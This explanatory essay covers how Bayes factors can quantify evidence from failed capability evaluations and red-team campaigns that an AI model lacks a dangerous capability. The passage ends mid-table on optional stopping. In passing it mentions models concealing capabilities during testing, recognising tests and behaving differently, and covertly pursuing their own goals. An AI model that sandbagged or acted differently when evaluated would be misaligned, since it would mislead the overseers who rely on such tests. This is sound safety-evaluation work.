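# Bayes factors and evidence that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability

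## What is a Bayes factor, and what would it mean for tests to support absence?

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the observed data under one by their probability under the other. The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys developed the idea in the 1930s, and researchers in psychology, medicine and other fields now use it alongside or instead of ordinary significance tests. Unlike those tests, a Bayes factor can support the hypothesis that something is absent. This is useful to companies that build large AI models, which often want to argue from test results that a model cannot do something dangerous.

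### The inability argument

Developers look for dangerous behaviour in two main ways. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, they give the model a set of tasks that stand in for a harmful activity, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and measure how many it completes. In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers and try to make the system behave harmfully by whatever means they can find. In Google DeepMind's approach, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), capability evaluations establish whether a model needs safeguards, and red teaming establishes whether those safeguards suffice.

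A negative result therefore means different things in the two settings. If a red team fails against a model that refuses harmful requests, the refusals may have held, and the model could still do the task without them. Evaluators who want to measure capability have reason to remove the safeguards first. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes testing a "helpful-only" variant, which has no safeguards, on influence campaigns.

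Negative results matter most inside a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety cases formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and AI developers have borrowed the method. The simplest version for AI is the inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

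*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual steps in arguing that a system lacks a dangerous capability. A red team lists the strategies by which the system, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. It then designs harmless "proxy tasks", chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies. Developers train the system on demonstrations of the proxy tasks, and it still fails. The argument also assumes that this training brings out what the system can do, that the system will not pick up the ability after release, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers. The failed tasks bear directly on only one step of this argument. Clymer and colleagues also note that developers can prove a system has a capability by demonstrating it, whereas a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt, or that the system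 hid what it could do.

In 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that developers relied largely on inability arguments, implicit or explicit, which claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This argument has since become harder to make in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, a formal level in its risk framework, in its coming model Astra. By September, it had confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) for the released GPT-6 Astra that the model had reached that level. Developers still use the argument in biology and chemistry. Also in September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 "falls short" of its CB-2 threshold, the point at which a model could replace the rare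 experts needed to make novel weapons. A Bayes factor is one way to quantify such uncertainty.

### From prior odds to posterior odds

Suppose, as an invented example, that a test procedure detects a certain capability 95 times in 100 when a model has it, and never raises a false alarm. Evaluators run the procedure once on a new model and find nothing. If the capability is absent, this negative result was certain: its probability is 1. If the capability is present, its probability is 0.05. Statisticians call these two numbers the likelihoods of the two hypotheses. Dividing one by the other gives the Bayes factor for absence:

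The Bayes factor for absence is the probability of the results if the capability is absent divided by their probability if it is present. When these probabilities are 1 and 0.05, respectively, the Bayes factor is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

A value above 1 favours absence and a value below 1 favours presence. Many authors invert the ratio, so a published value of 0.05 may represent the same evidence as a value of 20 here.

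The factor does not give the probability that the capability is absent. That also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand, which enters as the prior odds: the probability of absence divided by the probability of presence, before the test. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, describe the Bayes factor as the number that updates these prior odds to the posterior odds, the odds after the test:

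posterior odds of absence = prior odds of absence × Bayes factor for absence.

An evaluator who gave absence a 50% chance before the tests had prior odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by the Bayes factor of 20 gives odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. A more sceptical colleague who gave absence a 10% chance started at 1 to 9 and ends at 20 to 9, or about 69%. The two agree on the strength of the test result but still disagree about the model, and the sceptic would be right to reject a statement such as "the tests show a 95% chance that the model is safe". A published Bayes factor is therefore more useful than a published posterior probability, because readers can apply it to their own prior odds.

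### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

Now suppose the procedure is poor and detects the capability only 5 times in 100 when it is present. Evaluators again find nothing, but the Bayes factor is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so an evaluator who began at 50% moves only to 51%. A factor this close to 1 is absence of evidence, because the test would very likely have found nothing whether or not the capability was present. Evidence of absence requires a factor well above 1, which means a result that would have been surprising if the capability were present.

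A p-value cannot distinguish these cases. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when this probability is below 0.05. With no successes, the p-value against the hypothesis "the model never succeeds" is exactly 1 for both the sharp procedure and the poor one, because the calculation doesn't include what would have happened if the capability were present.

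In ordinary science, how strongly a non-significant result supports the absence of an effect also depends on the study's sensitivity. Pawel and colleagues note that a study with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size, will miss that effect one time in five. If a reader learns only that such a study was "not significant at the 5% level", the Bayes factor for absence is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. At 30% power, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, writes that no scientific conclusion follows automatically from a non-significant result.

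The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published experiments, shows how much this matters in practice. It treated 15 of the original effects as null results and counted a replication as successful when both the original study and the repeat were non-significant. Eleven of the 15 succeeded by that rule. Pawel and colleagues recomputed the evidence and found only one pair in which both studies gave a Bayes factor for absence above 3. That pair had larger samples, and its factors were 5 and 4.1. In another pair, with very small samples, both factors were slightly below 1, so the results, if anything, favoured an effect.

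Significance testing has its own way to support absence, the equivalence test. Researchers first set a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then try to reject every effect of that size or larger. Even with a generous margin, only 4 of the 15 pairs passed. Bayes factors and equivalence tests both require researchers to specify what "present" would look like, which an ordinary significance test does not.

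Two sets of verbal labels for Bayes factors are in common use, one from Jeffreys and the other from a 1995 review by the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery. Both scales originally graded evidence against a null hypothesis, but they apply equally well to evidence for absence.

| Jeffreys: factor | Jeffreys: label | Kass and Raftery: factor | Kass and Raftery: label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Bare mention | 1 to 3 | Bare mention |
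| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 10 to 32 | Strong | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| 32 to 100 | Very strong | Above 150 | Very strong |
| Above 100 | Decisive | | |

These are conventions, and they differ from each other. A factor of 15 is "strong" for Jeffreys but only "positive" for Kass and Raftery. The strength of the evidence also doesn't change abruptly at the boundaries. *Behavioral markers of motor reserve*, a study of movement in older adults, reports two results that amount to factors for absence of about 2.8 and 3.8, on either side of the customary cut-off at 3. The paper does not treat the two as different in kind, and it states that neither would justify a positive claim of absence.

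A better standard, which Kaur (2026) derives in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, bases the required strength of evidence on the prior odds and on how bad each mistake would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, should ask for a Bayes factor of at least 100 in favor of absence. If the same regulator started with a 10% belief in absence, the required factor would be 900, and evidence conventionally labeled "strong" would be too weak in either case.

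### Turning a capability claim into two hypotheses

Calculating a Bayes factor requires a probability for the results under each hypothesis. The statement "the model lacks the capability" doesn't provide one, and neither do the thresholds that developers publish. OpenAI's Critical level refers to a model that can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so it is unclear whether a model that does this once in 500 runs meets it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is also a description in words.

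Goemans and colleagues chose a verbal risk threshold, arguing that nobody could yet evaluate numerical ones reliably and that a number would suggest more rigour than the field had. This seems a fair caution about the overall risk of catastrophe, but a Bayes factor concerns something more modest, the success rate on defined tasks. The step from those tasks to real-world harm needs a separate argument.

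Even a success rate depends on more than the model. Kaur lists four other factors: the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way evaluators sample their tests. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance, and it can change the success rate greatly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, report that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, in one benchmark. With new supporting software around the same model, the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

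Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds. This objection looks decisive against a claim about everything a model could ever do. It has less force against a claim about the model's success rate under stated elicitation methods, which test results can support or undermine. However, the narrower claim covers only attackers whose methods are no better than the evaluators'.

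The claim must also specify what the rate measures. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates tasks that a model can no longer do from tasks that it does only on some attempts, because a single pass rate can fail to distinguish them. A 60% pass rate over ten tasks might come from a model that always solves six and never solves the other four, or from one that solves each of nine tasks on only some attempts. If the concern is an attacker who can keep retrying, the second model is more capable.

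Finally, the claim needs a threshold rate, the lowest success rate per attempt at which the capability counts as dangerous. For example, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training affects reasoning, counts a task as out of a model's reach when the success probability is below about 0.023, roughly the rate that 128 failures in a row can exclude with 95% confidence. That cut-off comes from the number of samples it was feasible to draw, whereas the threshold for a dangerous capability would have to come from the harm that a given success rate would allow.

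An evaluator can then write down two hypotheses. The absence hypothesis might be that, with the stated tools and training, the model's success rate per attempt is zero, and the presence hypothesis might be that it is at least 1 in 100. The exact wording matters because one genuine success refutes the claim that the model cannot do the task at all, but may barely weaken the claim that it succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts satisfies the weaker claim, and over a million attempts it would succeed about 500 times.

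The presence hypothesis also needs careful definition. Kaur considers a contrast between "capable" and "incapable under any elicitation", with no minimum success rate, and finds that negative results give a factor of about 1 however many there are. This is because a model that succeeds extremely rarely still counts as capable, and it would produce almost the same clean record as an incapable one. Setting a minimum rate such as 1 in 100 solves this problem, but a model with a true rate of 1 in 500 then fits neither hypothesis. For such a model, the factor will still favour whichever hypothesis fits the results better, but the 95% in the earlier example would rest on the false assumption that one of the two is true.

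"At least 1 in 100" also covers every rate from 1% to 100%. To get a single probability for the results, the evaluator must either pick one rate or take a weighted average over the range. Pawel and colleagues call this choice the main challenge with Bayes factors, because researchers who assume different effects will get different answers from the same data. They recommend that people who know the subject make the choice before collecting data.

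The same tests can support one claim of absence more strongly than another. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. They asked whether the evidence was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison a Bayes factor measures. They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reported no numbers, because the likelihoods would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

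Evaluators seldom have only one result to weigh. Internal teams, outside testers and later red-team campaigns add results over weeks or months, and evaluators can recompute the Bayes factor after each one, making it a running Bayes factor. Can a running Bayes factor show when the accumulated red-team and capability results support the absence of a dangerous capability?

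## How much does a run of failed attempts count in favour of absence?

In the simplest case for a running Bayes factor, a model makes repeated, independent attempts at the same kind of task and fails every time. How strongly each failure favours absence depends on two rates. Let q1 be the success rate per attempt that evaluators would record if the capability were present, and q0 the rate they would record if it were absent. The rate q0 may be above zero because a scorer can mistake a wrong answer for a right one.

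### The arithmetic of an all-negative result

A single failure has probability 1 − q0 under absence and 1 − q1 under presence. It therefore multiplies the Bayes factor for absence by (1 − q0) ÷ (1 − q1). Because the attempts are independent, these multipliers compound, and after n failures:

Bayes factor for absence = [(1 − q0) ÷ (1 − q1)]^n.

If a model without the capability never succeeds, q0 is 0 and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1 − q1)^n. Each failure then raises the factor by about 11% when q1 is 1 in 10, but by only about 0.1% when q1 is 1 in 1,000. The table gives the number of consecutive failures needed to reach factors of 20, 100 and 900. The regulator described earlier would require a factor of 100 if it started with a 50% belief in absence, and 900 if it started with a 10% belief.

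| Success rate if present (q1) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 100 | Factor of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 | 65 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 677 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,799 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 68,021 |

Raising the standard of evidence from a Bayes factor of 20 to 900 takes a little over twice as many attempts, whereas lowering the threshold rate tenfold takes ten times as many. Evaluators who argue about whether 20 is "strong" enough are therefore usually arguing about the choice that has less effect on the number of attempts needed.

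The first column of results is a version of the rule of three, which medical statisticians use when a trial records no cases of a side effect. If n patients show no cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) If the true rate were at that limit, the probability of seeing no cases would be only 5%, so the Bayes factor for a zero rate over that rate is again 20. Kaur calculates that 520 harmless responses put the upper limit at about 1 in 174. The same responses give a Bayes factor of only 1.7 for a zero rate over a rate of 1 in 1,000.

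In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a one-sided significance test of whether the success rate lies below a stated threshold. They applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results had too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. A Bayes factor calculated at the same thresholds would also suffer from having too few trials.

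All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent. Prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred failures from one template are weaker evidence of absence than a hundred independent failures.

### The choice of presence hypothesis

Suppose a model has failed 99 times and q0 is zero. If presence means a success rate of exactly 1 in 100, the factor for absence is 2.7. If it means 1 in 1,000, the factor is 1.1. If the evaluator instead treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely under presence, the factor is 100. On Jeffreys's scale, the same 99 failures are worth no more than a bare mention under the first two assumptions and are on the border of "decisive" under the third.

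The figure of 100 comes from averaging the probability of n failures, (1 − p)^n, over all success rates p between 0 and 1. That average is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so the factor is n + 1. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the result to a 1932 paper by the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane, which also contains the first Bayes factor ever computed. Haldane wanted to know how strongly an unbroken run of instances supports a universal law, and "this model never succeeds" is a law of that kind.

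A factor of 100 from 99 failed attempts is less impressive than it looks, because most of the evidence is against a model that succeeds often, which may be a possibility that nobody took seriously. Under the even weighting of success rates, a capable model would succeed on half its attempts on average, so the first failure alone doubles the factor. Before any attempts, 99% of the weight lies on rates above 1 in 100. After 99 failures, most of those rates are implausible, and if the capability is present, about 63% of the weight lies on rates below 1 in 100.

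An evaluator who expects a capable model to succeed only rarely can weight the low rates more heavily. A convenient way to do this is the beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. The version called Beta(1, b) has a mean of 1 ÷ (1 + b), and a larger b pushes more of the weight toward zero. The factor after n failures is then

Bayes factor for absence = 1 + n/b,

which Wagenmakers and colleagues give in mirror image, for a run of successes. With b = 1, every rate is equally likely and the formula returns n + 1. With b = 99, the mean rate is 1 in 100, and 99 failures give a factor of only 2.

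The Bayes factor against Beta(1, 99) grows linearly with the number of failures, whereas the factor against a fixed rate grows exponentially. Against a fixed rate of 1 in 100, a factor of 20 takes 299 failures and a factor of 900 takes 677. Against Beta(1, 99), which has the same average rate, the same factors take 1,881 and 89,001 failures. The growth is slower because Beta(1, 99) gives some weight to rates such as one in a million, which runs of this length can hardly rule out.

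Statisticians know this as a general weakness of common Bayesian tests. According to Johnson and Rossell (2010), in *On the use of non-local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests*, most of these tests use priors that give weight, under the alternative, to values also consistent with the null hypothesis. As a result, evidence for a true effect accumulates exponentially, while evidence for a true null accumulates more slowly than the sample grows. Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *On Bayes factor functions*, report that in a standard test of an average, the factor for a true null grows only with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times as large. With unbroken failures, the factor grows faster, roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, because n failures rule out rates down to roughly 1/n. Slow growth also affects cancer trials.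 *Bayesian designs of phase II oncology trials to select maximum effective dose* notes that trials designed with such priors cannot stop early when the null hypothesis is true.

Johnson and Rossell's remedy is a "non-local" prior, which falls to zero at the null value. A threshold rate is a cruder version of the same idea. It gives no weight to rates between zero and the threshold, which restores the exponential growth of the Bayes factor. But a model whose true rate is below the threshold can still produce strong evidence for absence. With a threshold of 1 in 100, a model whose true rate is 1 in 500 has a 55% chance of failing 299 times in a row, which would produce a factor of 20 for absence.

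The factor also depends on how the evaluator weights the success rates above the threshold. After 99 failures, spreading the weight evenly from 1% to 100% gives a factor of 270 in favour of absence, while putting all the weight on 1% gives 2.7. An evaluator could truthfully describe either calculation as a test of the hypothesis "at least 1 in 100". Higher success rates make a run of failures less probable, so no weighting of rates above the threshold can give a smaller factor than the threshold rate does. Anyone who accepts the 1% threshold must therefore accept a factor of at least 2.7, whatever they believe about the higher rates.

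The opposite mistake, defining presence so broadly or ambitiously that the data easily refute it, is known as Bartlett's paradox. The statistician M. S. Bartlett raised it in 1957, in what *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls a crucial correction to a paper by Dennis Lindley. When the alternative hypothesis spreads its prior probability over a very wide range of effects, little of it falls near the effect in the data, and the Bayes factor favours the null for that reason alone. For example, a meta-analysis of five studies estimated that exercise soon after breast-cancer surgery multiplied the odds of seroma, a build-up of fluid, by about 1.5. If a statistician allows for ever larger effects under the alternative, the Bayes factor for "no effect" keeps climbing, though the data are the same.

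Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so an evaluator cannot widen the range without limit, but can still expect too much of a capable model. With b = 0.1, the average success rate if the capability is present is 91%, and 99 failures give a factor of 991 for absence. A developer who wanted an impressive number could get one by comparing absence with a superhuman version of the capability.

One response is to replace the single factor with a Bayes factor function, which Datta and colleagues recommend. This is a curve that shows the factor for each effect size the alternative might assume. In their worked example, an unremarkable result from 100 observations gives almost no support to the null if the assumed effect is tiny, and very strong support if it is half a standard deviation. The curve is easy to calculate for an evaluation in which every attempt failed. With 299 failures and q0 at zero,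 the factor in favour of absence is over 4 million if the alternative assumes a success rate of 1 in 20, about 20 for 1 in 100, 1.35 for 1 in 1,000 and 1.03 for 1 in 10,000. Readers can then look up the factor for the success rate that worries them.

The absence hypothesis assumes that a success rate of exactly zero has a real chance of being true. An older analysis by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all rates as equally likely and gave no separate probability to zero. Under that analysis, after 99 failures the chance that the next million attempts will also fail is about 1 in 10,000. Haldane's version starts by giving a rate of exactly zero a 50% probability, and the same 99 failures then make a million further failures 99% probable. Nearly all of this difference comes from the initial 50%. That 50% may be reasonable for a task that needs knowledge the model has never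 been exposed to, but it's harder to defend for a model that generates its answers partly at random and might produce the right steps by chance.

### How rare a capability can testing rule out?

Kaur asks what evaluators' limited budgets imply for rare harms. The central idea is the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds under a fixed testing budget. Each evaluation has one ceiling for results that point toward safety and another for results that point toward danger. For a fixed set of prompts, the safety ceiling is the Bayes factor when none of the responses is harmful. Rescoring or regrouping the same responses cannot raise it.

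Kaur compares two non-zero harm rates, and usually sets the lower at half the higher, because safety reports most often claim a reduction of about 50%. The results therefore concern whether a model is half as harmful, and they need adjusting before anyone applies them to absence. The lower rate takes the place of q0, so each clean response is worth about half as much as it would be against a rate of zero. At a higher rate of 1 in 100, a factor of 100 takes 915 clean responses, against 459 in the earlier table. Kaur gives these sample sizes:

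| Higher harm rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur's two theorems describe the two sides of a boundary. Let N be the largest number of independent trials anyone can afford, F the factor they want, and r the lower rate as a fraction of the higher. The boundary is then at a harm rate of approximately

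ln F ÷ [N × (1 − r)].

If the harm rate is above this boundary, enough clean results will reach the factor F within the available trials (first theorem), but if it is below, they will not, however varied the prompts (second theorem). With 100,000 trials and r at one half, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000 for a factor of 2 and about 1 in 11,000 for a factor of 100.

Both theorems follow from rearranging the formula for an all-negative result, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. If the lower rate is zero and the desired factor is 20, the boundary is 3/N, which is the rule of three again. The theorems are useful in practice because an evaluator can use them to work out, before testing begins, the most that a clean result could establish, which may be almost nothing if the harm is rare enough.

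Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic capability falls below the boundary, because nobody has measured the relevant rates well. But an attacker may have the budget for more attempts than an evaluator, which gives some reason for concern. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who makes 100,000 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes a million should expect about ten.

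The boundary applies to a fixed scoring rule. If evaluators also count partial completions as successes, the rate they are looking for rises, and a capability that was too rare to test for may become common enough to test. They must then also argue that partial completions are connected to the real danger. Kaur also leaves open whether adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to the model, could find rare harms with far fewer attempts than the formula requires.

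With 520 prompts and r at one half, Kaur finds that a clean record and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 1 in 750. Above that rate, the clean record is stronger. At 1 in 100, for instance, a clean record favours the lower rate by a factor of 13.7, while one harmful output in 520 still favours it by a factor of 6.8.

When the higher rate is 1 in 100, both results favour the lower rate. A model with the higher rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 responses, so producing only one is mild evidence for the lower rate. A single harmful output counts against the lower rate only when the higher rate is below about 1 in 375. The clean record therefore outweighs contrary evidence only when the higher rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. Kaur notes the change of direction, but the headline claim that a clean record can outweigh a reproduced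 failure sounds much broader. The claim also cannot hold when the lower rate is zero, because one genuine success then refutes absence.

When a dangerous task has several steps, evaluators can partly get around the limit by testing each step separately. In a 2024 evaluation, Phuong and colleagues divided a task into four milestones, started two early Gemini models from a prepared state at each one, and ran each model ten times per milestone. Both models failed every unaided run. The researchers assumed beforehand that all success rates at each milestone were equally likely, and calculated a 97.5% probability that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have given an upper bound of only about 1 in 12.

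The Bayes factor improves in the same way. Suppose a system with the capability has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing all four milestones in a row. If that chance comes from a 1 in 10 success rate at each milestone, 40 failures at individual milestones give a factor of 68 for absence, compared with 1.004 for 40 failures on the whole task. Any other way of dividing the 1 in 10,000 among the milestones gives a factor larger than 68.

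This extra strength depends on assumptions that were not checked in the test runs. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), who reanalysed the record in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, identify the main one, which is that the agent is no more likely to succeed in a real run than from the prepared starting points. Another is that there is no other route to the goal. They cite earlier work that found milestone estimates can understate how often an agent completes the whole task.

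They also show that what the record implies depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, then under their assumptions the 40 failures support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the failures support that claim for only 10 attempts. Many real attackers can save their progress, so the second figure seems safer to plan with.

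### Detection rates and positive controls

The calculations so far use a value of q1 that the evaluator chooses. In a red-team campaign, q1 should also be measured, because it depends on how well the testers can bring out a capability the model has. Evaluators can estimate it by running the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and counting how often the procedure detects it. Without this measurement, a failed campaign could mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the campaign was weak.

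Kaur measures the evidence from each failed campaign in bits, where each bit doubles the Bayes factor. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90% of the time when the capability is present and 10% of the time when it is absent. Failure is then nine times as likely when the capability is absent (90%) as when it is present (10%), so each failure multiplies the Bayes factor for absence by 9, which is 3.17 bits. Three failures multiply it by 729. With a fixed prompt set, distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,400 clean responses to provide as much evidence as one of these failures.

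Now suppose the campaign succeeds 90% of the time when the capability is present and 85% of the time when it is absent. This might happen if the testers supplied most of the expertise themselves, or if the scorer accepted answers that only looked dangerous. Each failure then multiplies the factor by 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5, or 0.58 bits, so five failures provide less evidence than one failure in the better campaign. If both rates were 90%, failures would provide no evidence, however many there were. An attack success rate alone, however high, therefore doesn't show how much evidence a failure provides. Evaluators also need a negative control, a model they know lacks the capability, to estimate q0.

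Kaur is affiliated with APIsec Research Labs, part of a security-testing company that has an interest in the conclusion that skilled campaigns are more informative than fixed prompt sets. Anyone can check the formula, but Kaur chose the rates of 90%, 10% and 85% to illustrate how it behaves. Whether real campaigns discriminate that well is an empirical question.

A positive control with only a few runs leaves the detection rate very uncertain. Suppose a campaign detects the capability in nine out of ten runs on the control model and produces no false alarms. If the detection rate, q1, is taken as 0.9, three failed campaigns on a new model give a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of absence. But the true rate could be as low as about 61%, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. At that rate, three failures give a factor of about 16. A cautious evaluator would report the smaller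 figure or run the control more often.

The control also has to resemble a model that has only just crossed the danger threshold. If evaluators use a model far above the threshold, they will learn how often the campaign detects an obvious capability, and q1 will be too high for a model that barely exceeds it. Kaur adds that q1 will also be too high if the new model recognises the test and behaves differently from the control.

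Finally, q1 must refer to the same unit as n. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one campaign and made one attempt. If q1 is the success rate per campaign, counting each message as an attempt would count one failed campaign as a hundred failures. Kaur thinks this is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour. A second attempt must use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

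### When one attempt succeeds

Suppose a model fails 299 times, giving a Bayes factor of 20 for absence against a success rate of 1 in 100, and then succeeds once. If absence means a rate of exactly zero and the scoring is perfect, that success would be impossible under absence. The Bayes factor therefore falls to zero and stays there, however many failures follow.

Scorers make mistakes. A recorded success multiplies the factor for absence by q0 ÷ q1, where q0 and q1 are the probabilities of recording a success on one attempt if the capability is absent or present, respectively. Suppose the scorer wrongly records a success in 1 of every 1,000 failed attempts and never misses a genuine one. Then q0 is 0.001. If the capability is present with a true success rate of 1 in 100, q1 is about 0.011, including a few false successes. The recorded success divides the factor by 11, from 20 down to about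 1.8. It would take another 238 failures to return to 20.

The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the scorer wrongly passes only one in 100,000 failed attempts, the same success divides the factor by about 1,000, to about 0.02, which favours presence by roughly 50 to 1. Evaluators who see an unexpected success should therefore check whether it is real before updating, by reading the transcript, testing the output or repeating the attempt. They must also base the false-alarm rate on measurements of the scorer, because an evaluator who assumes a high rate only after seeing an unwelcome success can dismiss almost any success.

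When a scorer mistakes successes for failures, each recorded failure is weaker evidence of absence. If the scorer misses half of all real successes, a true success rate of 1 in 100 produces a recorded rate of 1 in 200, and reaching a Bayes factor of 20 takes 598 recorded failures instead of 299.

A single success lowers the Bayes factor for absence by less when the claim of absence is weaker. If absence means a rate of 1 in 1,000 and presence a rate of 1 in 100, a genuine success divides the factor by 10. In Kaur's usual comparison, the rate for absence is half the rate for presence, so a success divides the factor by only 2, however rare the harm.

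## May the evaluator check after every test and stop when the Bayes factor is high?

Evaluators who update a Bayes factor after every attempt may want to stop once it is high enough. Statisticians call this optional stopping, which means using the results so far to decide whether to collect more. In ordinary significance testing, it raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model. Suppose evaluators want to show, at the 5% level, that a model succeeds on fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. They plan 299 attempts and will accept no successes. The model succeeds once, so they extend the test to 473 attempts, which would have been long enough to allow one success if planned from the start. After a second success, they extend it to 628, which would have been long enough to allow two. Each test on its own would wrongly clear a model with a true rate of 1 in 100 just under 5% of the time. Evaluators willing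 to use all three in turn would clear it about 9% of the time, and further extensions would raise that figure.

### The case that stopping early does no harm

Many Bayesian statisticians think Bayes factors do not have this problem. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder (2014) quotes Dennis Lindley, who wrote in 1957 that if an experimenter keeps sampling until the Bayes factor reaches a chosen level, "the fact that he did so is irrelevant to a Bayesian".

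Stopping when the Bayes factor is high does not change how the factor is calculated. Suppose evaluators stopped at attempt 299 because the factor had just reached 20. They based each decision to continue or stop only on the results they had already seen. Given those results, each decision was equally probable whether the capability was present or absent. Its probability therefore multiplies both likelihoods by the same number, which cancels when one likelihood is divided by the other.

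Rouder supported the argument with a simulation, which de Heide and Grünwald (2018) repeated and extended in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. Under the null hypothesis, the measurements had a true average of zero. Under the alternative, the computer drew a true average from a bell curve centred on zero, then drew the measurements around that average. It generated 20,000 experiments of ten measurements under each hypothesis and calculated each experiment's posterior odds from even prior odds.

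The check was to group experiments with similar odds. Among those with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for the null, about 3.5 times as many should come from the null as from the alternative. De Heide and Grünwald call odds that pass this check calibrated, and these odds passed. The odds were still calibrated when Rouder used optional stopping, ending each experiment once the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or after 25 observations.

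Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models that lack a capability and 1,000 that have a 1 in 100 chance of success on each attempt, and stops testing each model when it succeeds or the Bayes factor for absence reaches 20. All of the incapable models reach 20, and so do about 50 of the capable ones. A factor of 20 therefore comes from an incapable model 20 times as often as from a capable one.

### Calibrated on average, but not at a fixed rate

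De Heide and Grünwald accept this result but object that it holds only on average over the prior, the distribution of possible effects that the Bayes factor assumes. Rouder's simulation drew a new true effect from exactly that distribution for every experiment. A real experiment has one true effect, and researchers often choose the prior because it is standard or convenient.

They therefore repeated the check with a fixed true effect. In their example, wheat grows to an average of 1 metre with an old fertiliser and 1.3 metres with a new one, and the Bayes factor uses a standard prior that allows for enormous effects. With ten observations, the calculated odds differed somewhat from the observed odds. The mismatch was much larger when the experiments could stop early at 10 to 1, and in the runs that did, the calculated odds were on average well above the observed odds.

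The mismatch can be extreme when every attempt fails. Suppose an evaluator assumes that, if the capability is present, all success rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. The Bayes factor for absence then reaches 20 after 19 failures. If the rates of 1,000 capable models are spread evenly over that range, about 50 of the models would fail 19 times in a row, so the odds are calibrated. But if every capable model has a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about 981 of them would fail all 19 attempts, and a capable model would produce a factor of 20 almost as often as an incapable one.

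How badly calibration fails depends on the prior, and de Heide and Grünwald distinguish four types:

| Type | Prior | Under optional stopping |
|---|---|---|
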